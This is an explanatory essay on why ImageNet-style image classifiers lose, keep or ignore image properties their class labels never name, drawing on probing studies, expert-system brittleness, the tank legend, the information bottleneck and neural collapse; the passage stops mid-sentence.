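# Why image classifiers fail on features their training labels never named, and how benchmark accuracy can hide it

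## What does a class label tell a network about an image, and what does it leave out?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "beagle" or "airliner". Since about 2012, people have usually built classifiers by training a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network gives the right names for a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. The procedure checks only these names, but a photograph also shows other properties, such as an animal's pose, the number of objects or the colour of a strap. Researchers can test what happens to this information inside the network, and the answer differs from one property to another.

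### One label per picture

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, filed under nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges English words by meaning. An "ImageNet classifier" is usually a network trained on the subset used in a yearly competition from 2010 onwards. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that from 2012 to 2014 this subset had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test how well entrants could separate categories that look alike. Dogs now account for 120 of the 1,000 classes, including the beagle.

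Each ImageNet image has one label because marking every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. In Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, *imagenet 1k*, the label is a whole number that stands for a class name. "Beagle" is 162 in the University of Waikato's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, between the basset hound at 161 and the bloodhound at 163.

To build ImageNet, its creators typed the name of each class into several search engines and collected the results. They then showed paid workers grids of these pictures with the class definition, and the workers ticked every picture that contained such an object. The instructions encouraged them to tick a picture even if it was cluttered, held several objects, or showed the object partly hidden. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose among names and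 did not know the other classes. So the workers only confirmed the class name used in the search, and nobody described the pictures.

Suppose a training image shows a beagle on a lawn. The dog faces left, a bucket hides one of its four legs, and its lead is red. The training procedure receives the pixels and the number 162. Nobody could tell from that number alone which way the dog faces, how many legs are visible, what colour the lead is, or whether the animal has an extra part such as a second tail. An *unlabelled property* is anything true of an image that is not given in the training labels.

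Even "dog" is an unlabelled property in this sense. WordNet files beagles under dogs and dogs under mammals, but Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined several ImageNet classifiers and found that their training made no use of this hierarchy. Class 162 (beagle) is no closer to class 161 (basset hound) in training than it is to the class for airliners.

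### From pixels to a name

Most of the networks at issue are *convolutional* networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of them called ResNets. The 50-layer version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network lays each filter over one patch of the image after another, multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's output, and after training their filters respond to increasingly complex features.

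The last convolution layer computes 2,048 numbers, one per filter, at each position of a 7-by-7 grid over the image. The network then averages each filter's numbers over the 49 positions. This discards where each filter responded, except to the extent that the filters themselves encode position. Researchers call the numbers a network computes at a layer its *representation* of the image at that layer. The 2,048 averages are the representation at the *penultimate layer*, the last layer before the class scores.

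Write $h$ for those 2,048 numbers. Each class $k$ has its own 2,048 weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and the network computes a raw score, the *logit*:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A function called softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes instead of 1,000, logits of 5 for beagle, 3 for basset and 1 for bloodhound would give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

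Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and for classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class. If the label is "beagle", the loss in the small example is 0.14. If it is "bloodhound", the loss is 4.14. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9. The procedure works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Seen from the logits, the correction has a very simple form:

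$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other 999. The label enters the calculation only through $t$. A label is one of 1,000 names, so it carries about 10 bits of information if all are equally likely. Every beagle photograph in the collection has the same $t$.

He and colleagues repeated this step up to 600,000 times with 256 images at a time, or roughly 120 passes through the training set. They also cropped each image at random and sometimes replaced it with its mirror image, a common way to get more variety from the same photographs. The beagle on the lawn therefore faces left on some passes and right on others, but the target is always 162. The label already leaves out direction, and mirroring also pushes the network toward giving the same class scores whichever way the dog faces. The 2,048 numbers used to compute those scores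 may still differ between the two versions.

The usual measure of success is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of test images for which the network scores the given label highest. The competition used a more lenient count, top-5, which accepts an answer if the given label is among the five highest-scoring classes. In 2015 the 50-layer ResNet had a top-1 accuracy of about 77% on the validation images and a top-5 error of 6.7%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the competition's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. Both counts are forms of *benchmark accuracy*, which compares predicted labels with given labels on a fixed set of images. Even a score of 100% on either count would not show how a network treats leads or legs.

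A trained network can learn more than its labels state. Alsallakh and colleagues sorted the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers by class and found that more than 98% of them stayed within one of two large groups, natural objects or man-made ones. No label marked that division, but the visual similarities within each group were enough for the networks to learn it.

### Four failures on the same photograph

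"The network fails on properties it was never taught" can describe at least four different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A network with 1,000 outputs, each tied to the name of a class, cannot report which way a beagle is facing, because no combination of those outputs means "left". This is a *missing output*, and the list of classes is enough to establish it. The network's inability to report the direction proves nothing more, since its penultimate layer could still record that direction to the nearest degree. Alsallakh and colleagues found units inside GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, that responded to poses mammals and wheeled vehicles have in common, although pose appears nowhere in the labels and GoogLeNet has no output for it.

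Engineers can add an output that a network lacks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) did this with an ImageNet vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them instead of sliding filters across it. They gave it ten outputs, for the counts one to ten, and trained it further on simple pictures of black squares and rectangles until it counted correctly on every training and test image. The missing output was therefore not a permanent barrier to counting. But the result doesn't show whether the network represented anything like a count beforehand, because the further training could have created that representation.

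*Lost information* means that the property can be recovered only poorly, or not at all, from the representation being examined. In the extreme case, the photograph of the beagle and its mirror image produce the same 2,048 numbers, so no output layer could tell left from right. To test for loss, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the property from the representation. If the probe gets the direction right about half the time on new photographs, it does no better than chance. A more complex probe might still succeed, and an earlier layer may hold what a later one has dropped, so any claim of loss should specify the layer and the type of probe.

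A network can also lose information about a feature only partly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained convolutional networks to classify artificial images by just one feature (shape, colour or texture), then tried to recover the features that were irrelevant to the task. They recovered these less accurately from the trained networks than from an untrained one, but still better than chance.

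Now suppose the lawn photograph has a companion in which the beagle has a second tail, and a probe on the penultimate layer reliably tells two-tailed dogs from ordinary ones. The network still outputs "beagle" with the same confidence for both photographs. The second tail may then be *unused information*, which means that the property is recoverable from the representation but does not affect the answer when it should. Whether it should depends on the task. A beagle with two tails is still a beagle, so the output is correct if the task is to name the breed. But if a veterinary practice has built a tool on top of the network to pick out unusual animals, the second tail should affect the output, and it is a fault that it doesn't.

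A network can hold information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network with three input numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its middle layer computes three values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output layer multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0, respectively, and adds the results. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first middle value, but overwriting that value with any other number would not change the output. An accurate probe therefore cannot show whether the network uses the information, a limitation that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a central weakness of the method.

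An intervention can settle whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it. Huang and Chang ran their counting network on two images with different numbers of objects, copied the internal values for one patch from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the answer moves towards the count in the first image, the copied values affect it. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from patches that contained an object with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly from such patches, yet copying them could change the answer. The experiment used 20 pairs of artificial images, and the count was by then a labelled property. The network as a whole also did use the count, through a separate summary position that determined the answer at the end. The experiment therefore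 shows a gap between the information present and the information used at particular places in a network, but not that a whole network ignores information it holds.

The red lead can also cause a different problem. If most beagles in the training set wear red leads and hardly any other dogs do, a network that raises the beagle score whenever it detects a red lead will have a lower loss and do better on test images from the same source. But it may label a basset hound on a red lead "beagle". The lead is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label on the training and test images but fails when conditions change. A probe is little help here, since the lead's colour could be readable whether or not the network uses it to classify the dog. A better test is to recolour the lead without changing the dog and see whether the class scores change, which they shouldn't. This differs from the problem of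 unused information, where the network's answer stays the same even though it should change.

Real cues are often less clear-cut than the example in the lead. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for the units in GoogLeNet that mattered most to the class "strawberry", and the first of them detected red objects. The network often misclassified unripe strawberries and strawberries in black-and-white photographs. Ripe strawberries really are red, and people rely on the colour too, so the cue is hardly an accident of how the images were collected. But a person can still name the fruit in a black-and-white photograph, where the network's dependence on colour has the same effect as a shortcut.

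One property can be subject to several of these failures at once. For example, the network has no output for the colour of the lead, but it may still use that colour as a shortcut to choose the breed. However, information cannot be both lost and unused for the same layer and reader, because it counts as unused only if the reader can recover it from that layer.

None of this requires an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a network err. The beagle, its second tail and its red lead could all appear in an ordinary photograph.

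## What did brittleness mean in earlier AI, and does the word fit image classifiers?

Researchers often call image classifiers brittle. A *brittle* system performs well under the conditions its designers built and tested it for, but fails abruptly just outside them. In the 1980s, researchers used the word for expert systems, programs that followed rules that people wrote by hand and learned nothing from examples.

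### Rules and their edges

An expert system gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules collected from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how it worked. The physician answered questions about the patient's name, sex and age, then about suspected bacteria, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. MYCIN then recommended a course of antibiotics.

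The program behind this dialogue was a *production system*, a collection of rules that each have a pattern and an action. The program compares a rule's pattern with the facts in its database and carries out the action if they match. Otherwise, it tries another rule. In a program for skin diseases, a rule might have the pattern "the patient has spots, and the spots are reddish" and the action "add measles to the possible diagnoses". The patterns can refer only to the kinds of thing the programmers provided for, which McCarthy calls the program's ontology. MYCIN's ontology contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

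McCarthy reports that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks ended. The program had no rule about keeping the patient alive during treatment. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too, so MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense.

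McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. MYCIN did have one safeguard, a check for words missing from its vocabulary. If a physician typed the name of a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". The check didn't help in the cholera case, where MYCIN accepted the bacterium's name but lacked all the other relevant knowledge.

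Three years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described how abrupt such failures are. They wrote that expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence until they reach the limit of their knowledge, and then drop steeply. People have a broader plateau and a gentler fall because they can use more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, look for breaks as if it were a system of water pipes, or turn it off and on a few times, while an expert system has only its own rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to match a competent practitioner at many useful tasks, so a program could become good at its job without knowing much about anything else.

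Lenat and Feigenbaum's example of brittleness is an imaginary program for diagnosing skin diseases. Somebody describes a ten-year-old car covered in reddish spots, and the program diagnoses measles. The spots are presumably rust, though Lenat and Feigenbaum don't say. The rule about reddish spots could produce this mistake if the user enters an age of ten and truthfully reports reddish spots, since those answers match its pattern. No rule checks that the patient is a living thing, because a dermatologist would never need to ask. Their remedy was to give programs a vast store of ordinary knowledge, including facts as basic as "living things get diseases".

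### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests why such failures surprise people. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) distinguishes *performance*, success at a particular task, from *competence*, the wider ability we would expect of a person who could do the task. We constantly infer other people's competence from their performance, usually correctly, but Brooks argues that we are usually wrong when we do the same with machines.

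Brooks's example is a Google program from 2014 that wrote captions for photographs. One of its captions was "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee", according to a later essay of his quoted on the blog New Savanna (2020). In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a podcast interview, he says we would expect a person who wrote such a caption to be able to tell us roughly how big a Frisbee is, and to think us a little odd if we told them that Frisbees are tasty. The program could not answer any questions, such as whether a six-month-old could play or whether anyone could throw a Frisbee three miles. Today's vision-language models, trained on images together with text, can often answer such questions, so the example shows the limits of one early system and not of all machine vision.

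The same inference is unsafe for an image classifier, though it's natural to make. Anyone who can label a photograph "beagle" can also tell which way the dog is facing, but a network with high accuracy on beagles may not be able to. The opposite inference is also unsafe, because the network may have information about the dog's direction that it doesn't output.

This second point is easy to miss, as an earlier essay by Brooks, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), shows. Brooks considers a network that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. He argues that the network does not know how a baby's parts fit together, so it could label a jumbled collage of body parts "baby". The collage would be a good test of whether the arrangement of the parts affects the label, but Brooks describes no experiment. Even an unchanged label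 would not show whether the network represented the arrangement.

Brooks also uses the word "brittle." In a later essay, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that roads confront self-driving cars with endless rare events, from tumbleweed to loose sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers cope by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A system without such abilities needs training for each of these events, so he concludes that companies should restrict where they use it. His argument is close to Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument about general knowledge, applied to systems that learn.

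### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a brittle neural network is probably untrue. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trained a network to tell photographs of a wood with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same wood without them. The network also succeeded on photographs kept out of training, but it failed completely on a new set taken later. Somebody finally noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

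In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected dozens of versions of the tank story and found no primary source for any of them. Those that cite anything lead back only to a fairly recent retelling, such as Dreyfus's. The versions also contradict each other. Some put the tanks under clouds and the empty landscape in sunshine. Some have Soviet tanks, and one has plywood tanks. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky told a version in which the two rolls of film differed in brightness because of how they were developed, not because of the weather.

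Gwern traces the story to a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that could detect tanks. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had ever checked. Gwern suggests the talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on it in 1964. The paper mentions no such failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made it much harder for the network to rely on brightness.

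Gwern infers that Fredkin was listening to this team, and nobody can rule out a failure in some unpublished military project. But after more than half a century, the story still has no named researcher, date or report, so it can't count as evidence about neural networks. Researchers have documented real shortcuts in image networks, so the evidence for shortcuts doesn't depend on this story.

The story also describes a different fault from MYCIN's. MYCIN could choose antibiotics but failed when a case called for something else. The network in the story scored well without recognising tanks, because the test photographs had the same link between tanks and weather as the training photographs. "Brittle" covers both cases, but a broader set of rules would have helped MYCIN, while the tank network would have needed different photographs.

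### How far the comparison holds

The half of McCarthy's definition about unrecognised limitations fits image classifiers well. MYCIN's competence was limited to the entities and rules its designers had written down, and an ImageNet classifier is similarly limited by its list of classes and the photographs chosen to illustrate them. In some ways the classifier's limitation is worse, because MYCIN could at least reject an unknown word. The 50-layer ResNet accepts any 150,528 pixel values, and softmax always divides the whole probability among its 1,000 classes, so a photograph of something outside the list still receives the name of a class.

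McCarthy's other complaint, that expert systems are hard to extend, fits image classifiers much less well. To bring MYCIN up to date, someone had to add each new disease, test and drug. With image networks, as Gwern notes, engineers who have only a few hundred pictures for a new task typically start from an ImageNet network and train it further, because it already has useful filters for edges and other structures. They can also leave the network unchanged and use its final layers to summarize each image for another program. But retraining can erase earlier learning. *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a 2019 *Nature* feature by Douglas Heaven reposted by Portside, gives the example of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which lost what it had learned about Go when it was retrained for chess.

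The most important difference is that a failing expert system lacks the relevant fact altogether, while a trained network may hold a property its training labels never named, like the animal poses that Alsallakh and colleagues found in GoogLeNet. Anyone can search MYCIN's rules for death, find nothing and be sure that death played no part in its advice. A trained network has no list of contents to search, so researchers need probes and interventions. The repair may also differ, because MYCIN needed new knowledge, while a network that already represents which way a dog faces may need only an output for it.

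MYCIN also collected information that presumably had no influence on its choice of antibiotic, such as the patient's name. But a programmer could confirm this by reading the rules.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's idea of a sudden drop is only partly right for image classifiers. Gwern cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a classifier that had learned cars from ImageNet was 57% accurate on ImageNet cars and 36% on cars from another collection, PASCAL. That is a large loss, but far from total failure. Their classifier was a support vector machine, an older method, and Gwern points to later studies that generally found smaller gaps. But even if the decline is gradual on average, the answer for a particular photograph may be absurd. Heaven's feature describes tests on ordinary, unaltered photographs in which leading classifiers identified a mushroom as a pretzel and a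 dragonfly as a manhole cover.

Several researchers in the article thought the problem was inherent in the technology. "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks," said François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, traced the problem to how networks select features. A person recognises a lion by its ears, tail and mane, and ignores incidental details. A network trained to recognise aircraft may find that patches of colour, texture or background predict the label as well as wings do, and the label doesn't specify which to use. Chollet wanted to give networks new abilities, such as writing their own programs. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted to combine them with hand-written rules, although McCarthy had called rule-based systems brittle.

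The reply is that robustness has improved with scale. Gwern argues that a simple trick such as measuring brightness is unlikely to work across 1,000 classes and a million photographs from many sources, so training on more data and more tasks should favour features that generalise. He also mentions in passing several studies, including one on the BiT family of networks, that found much better robustness in extremely large convolutional networks. These studies count against the claim that brittleness is permanent, but they don't show that it disappears. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's terms, a larger network may have a broader plateau and still fail without warning at its edge.

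Better robustness would also leave much of the question about unlabelled properties open, because the usual tests check only the class name. Critics can also mistake a missing output for missing knowledge. Heaven writes that most computer-vision systems fail to recognise that a beer can is cylindrical, because they learned from flat images, but a classifier with no output for "cylindrical" couldn't report the shape even if it had learned it. Heaven also cites better evidence, an experiment in which Anh Nguyen and colleagues rotated familiar objects into unusual positions and found that some of the best classifiers then misnamed them. Those errors show that the class decision depended on the viewing angle when it shouldn't have, but they don't show whether the network had lost the object's shape.

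## Why does training on labels weaken some properties and keep others?

Training scores a network only on the class name, but it also changes how well the network represents properties the name leaves out. Some of these properties become harder to recover than they were before training, while others barely change. The way the loss is calculated partly explains this, and experiments with artificial images show the effect directly.

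### The signal at the penultimate layer

The loss changes with each logit at the rate $p_k - t_k$, and each logit changes with the representation $h$ in proportion to the class weights $w_k$. The chain rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\, w_k = W^\top (p - t)$$

Here $W$ is the table of class weights, with one row per class. This gradient measures how a small change in each of the 2,048 numbers would affect the loss, and the label affects the layers below only through this gradient.

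Take three classes with probabilities of 0.867 for beagle, 0.117 for basset and 0.016 for bloodhound, and suppose the label is "beagle". The three values of $p_k - t_k$ are $-0.133$, $0.117$ and $0.016$. They add up to zero, as they always must, because the probabilities and the targets each add up to 1. The gradient can therefore be written using only differences between class weights:

$$0.117\,(w_{\text{basset}} - w_{\text{beagle}}) + 0.016\,(w_{\text{bloodhound}} - w_{\text{beagle}})$$

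Three classes give two such differences, and $K$ classes give at most $K-1$, so the 50-layer ResNet, with 1,000 classes, has at most 999. But $h$ can vary in 2,048 independent directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its numbers. At least 1,049 of these directions get no direct signal from the loss at a given step, whatever the image and its label.

We call these directions *invisible* to the loss and the remaining ones *visible*. Moving $h$ in an invisible direction changes all 1,000 logits by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. If a left-facing beagle and its mirror image differed only in an invisible direction, the network would give them identical class probabilities, but a linear probe could still tell them apart perfectly.

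Properties in the invisible directions can survive training, because a zero gradient pushes neither to remove them nor to keep them. The class weights also change during training, so a direction that is invisible at one step may be visible later. Training changes the 2,048 numbers indirectly, by adjusting filters. A filter in an early layer affects many of those numbers at once, so a correction along the visible directions can also alter the invisible ones. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and may gradually weaken a property that the loss does not maintain.

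Earlier training can leave long-lasting traces in quantities that don't affect the loss. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) studied recurrent networks, which process their input one time step after another. Each network first learned one of two tasks for 30,000 passes through the training data, and then all of them learned the same third task. The quantities that affected the loss ended up with the same values in both groups, but the others still differed depending on which task a network had learned first.

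Irrelevant inputs can also disturb a hidden layer after a network has learned its task. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes a small network that learned to report a position on a ring from two useful inputs, while its other inputs were random noise. Its answers became nearly perfect, but further training kept changing which positions each hidden neuron responded to, and stronger noise sped this up. But the similarities between the hidden layer's responses to different positions stayed stable, which suggests that the information moved between neurons without disappearing. Neither experiment used an image classifier, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in image classifiers.

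### Irrelevant properties as interference

A property that does affect the class scores can raise the average loss. Suppose the beagle logit is 6 when the dog faces left and 4 when it faces right, while the basset logit stays at 3 and the bloodhound logit at 1. The losses are 0.055 and 0.349, an average of 0.20. If the dog's facing had no effect, the beagle logit would be 5 and the loss would be 0.14 for both photographs. The average is higher with the effect because it increases the loss on the right-facing dog more than it reduces the loss on the left-facing one.

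This is true in general because cross-entropy is a convex function of $h$ (its graph curves upward). With the class weights fixed, the average loss over several images of one class is never lower than the loss at their average representation. Differences within a class therefore tend to raise the loss in the visible directions and have no effect on it in the invisible ones. A property that helps separate the classes is an exception, because reducing its influence would make them harder to separate. This is how a red lead worn mostly by beagles can become a shortcut.

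Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out this cost for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Suppose one feature varies independently of all the others and contributes a vector $v$ to the compressed representation. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the reconstruction loss for the other features is

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

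where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance, $n$ is the total number of features, including this one, and $H$ measures how strongly the outputs for the other features respond to $v$. The parts of $v$ that disturb those outputs raise the loss, so training shrinks them. The parts that don't disturb them stay as they are.

Samanta and his co-authors ran an experiment without assuming that everything else stays fixed. They used an autoencoder that compressed 16 features into four numbers. They first trained 30 copies to reconstruct all the features, then trained the output for one feature, B, to stay near zero. Finally, they trained only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps. B no longer had any loss of its own, but the length of its contribution still fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When they repeated this last stage with B always absent from the input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2000, which shows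 that B had weakened because it interfered with the other outputs.

A linear probe could barely detect B after this. Its score fell from 0.867 to 0.508, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score of a more flexible probe made of decision trees fell from 0.931 to 0.718, and adding a little noise lowered it to 0.506. A faint and fragile trace of B therefore remained, although the linear probe alone would have suggested that it was lost. Samanta and colleagues' network is tiny and reconstructs numbers instead of naming objects, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ImageNet networks.

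### Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen measured the effect on images in which they controlled every feature. Each *Trifeature* image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They made 100 versions of every combination, 100,000 images in all, with the shape at a random position and tilted by up to 45 degrees. For each experiment they trained a network to name one feature, the target, using seven of its ten values, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

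The training sets had 3,430 images in which the three features were unrelated to each other. Hermann and Lampinen also kept some values of the other features out of training. For example, a network trained to classify colour might have had no squares or triangles in its training images, and then been tested on the colours of those shapes in the validation images. It could do well only if its answers did not depend much on shape.

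They used two convolutional networks, a 50-layer ResNet and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They first trained linear probes to read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of the untrained networks, whose filters were still random. The probes read all three features well above chance. Colour was the easiest, and the probes recovered it perfectly from the ResNet and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape came next and texture last. Random filters evidently preserve much of the information in an image, so a successful probe on a trained network does not prove that training put the feature there.

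Training then made the target easier to read wherever there was room for improvement. The other two features became harder to read, but could still be read with better than chance accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen found the same with a second set of images, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features were most readable in the last convolutional layer and became less readable with each later layer.

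Irrelevant features became harder to read at the ResNet's 2,048-dimensional layer even though it had room to keep them. With seven classes, the training loss can send a direct signal in at most six directions, which leaves at least 2,042 without one. The side effects of training and the interference described above could both contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate them. AlexNet had much less room, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed its last hidden layers to 29 numbers each. They left open how that width affected the results.

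In another experiment, two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could identify the class from either shape or colour. Both networks favoured one feature over the other. Colour remained much more readable than shape, and shape more readable than texture, as before training. The less favoured feature sometimes became less readable than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

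One possible reason is that whichever feature lowers the loss first gains a lasting advantage. Once colour alone is enough to give the right class a probability close to 1, the gradient term $p - t$ is close to zero, and little signal remains to teach the network about shape. This would also explain why partial agreement with the label did so little for a feature. When Hermann and Lampinen made one feature match the label perfectly and varied how often a second feature did, the second was usually no easier to read than before training until it matched the label 90% of the time.

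A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a smaller network strings of 32 ones and zeros with two clues to the label. The easy clue needed only a weighted sum, while the harder one required the network to check whether two digits differed. The network relied more on the easy clue even when it was right 80% of the time and the harder one was right 90% of the time. Even a non-linear probe then struggled to recover the harder clue, so the network had failed to build a complex feature that would have helped. It still kept simpler information that didn't help, since a probe could read single digits of the input with about 80% accuracy when they had no bearing on the label.

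*Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) also found that networks may learn only some of the useful features. Four local features of the images were relevant to the category, but after training, almost every neuron in the last layer responded most strongly to the dorsal fin, the lower end of the tail or both. None responded most strongly to either of the other two. This is weaker evidence than a failed probe, since many neurons together can encode a feature even if none of them responds most strongly to it.

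### Does training compress the image?

The *information bottleneck* is a broader theory of why irrelevant properties fade. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label and $T$ the representation at some layer, the best representation in this theory minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

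The first term measures the information the representation keeps about the image, the second measures the information it keeps about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A representation that distinguished beagles from all other classes but recorded nothing else about the photograph would do very well by this measure. In this theory, a network that discards the direction the dog is facing is doing what a good classifier should.

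Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks approach this ideal. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs, each made of 12 binary digits, and estimated the two quantities for every layer by sorting each neuron's activation into 30 bins. At first, the layers gained information about both the label and the input. Then, over a much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed it was largely why deep networks do well on new examples.

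In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued that the second phase came mostly from the type of neuron and the method of measurement. Without noise, an activation is an exact number, and the mutual information between such numbers and the input is generally infinite. Sorting the activations into bins makes it finite, but the result depends on the bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh neurons, whose output always lies between $-1$ and $1$. As the weights grow, most outputs move towards the two ends and fall into the same few bins, so the measured information falls.

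The compression phase disappeared when Saxe and his co-authors switched to ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. ResNets use ReLU neurons, so the objection matters for them. Saxe's team also found that tanh networks compressed just as much when each step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while others did badly even though they compressed.

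However, Saxe and colleagues did find that training removes information about irrelevant inputs. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that contributed only noise. The network's total information about the input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore gain information about an image overall while losing information about an irrelevant part. This loss agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's results and does not require a separate phase of forgetting.

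### When a class shrinks to a point

The strongest prediction that a network will lose properties its labels don't name comes from *neural collapse*. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this pattern in networks that kept training after they had learned to classify nearly all their training images correctly. The representations of the training images in each class moved towards the class average, and the averages moved towards being equally far apart. The class weights lined up with the averages, so the network came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

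Under complete collapse, every training photograph of a beagle would produce the same 2,048 numbers, so no probe could tell from them whether the dog faced left or right. The average for beagles would also be as far from the average for basset hounds as from the average for airliners, although beagles look much more like basset hounds.

This happens partly because the loss is convex, so differences within a class raise the average loss when they lie in directions that affect the classifier's output. A penalty on large weights or activations can remove differences in the other directions. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes this collapse as provably optimal for the standard objectives of training on labels, but the proofs concern simplified models. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that these models collapse exactly however small the penalty is, while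 the deepest layers of real networks usually keep some variation within a class, though less than the middle layers.

Papyan and his co-authors trained 480 networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet, so the tendency isn't limited to one dataset or design. Their conditions still differed from usual practice. They didn't mirror, crop or otherwise vary the images, and they counted the final phase on ImageNet as starting when training accuracy reached 99.6%. They also measured collapse on the training images, so two new photographs of beagles could still have different representations. Even small differences are enough for an accurate probe if they are consistent.

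### Higher accuracy, less reusable features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured how tightly classes cluster in more typical ImageNet networks. Their index of *class separation* is

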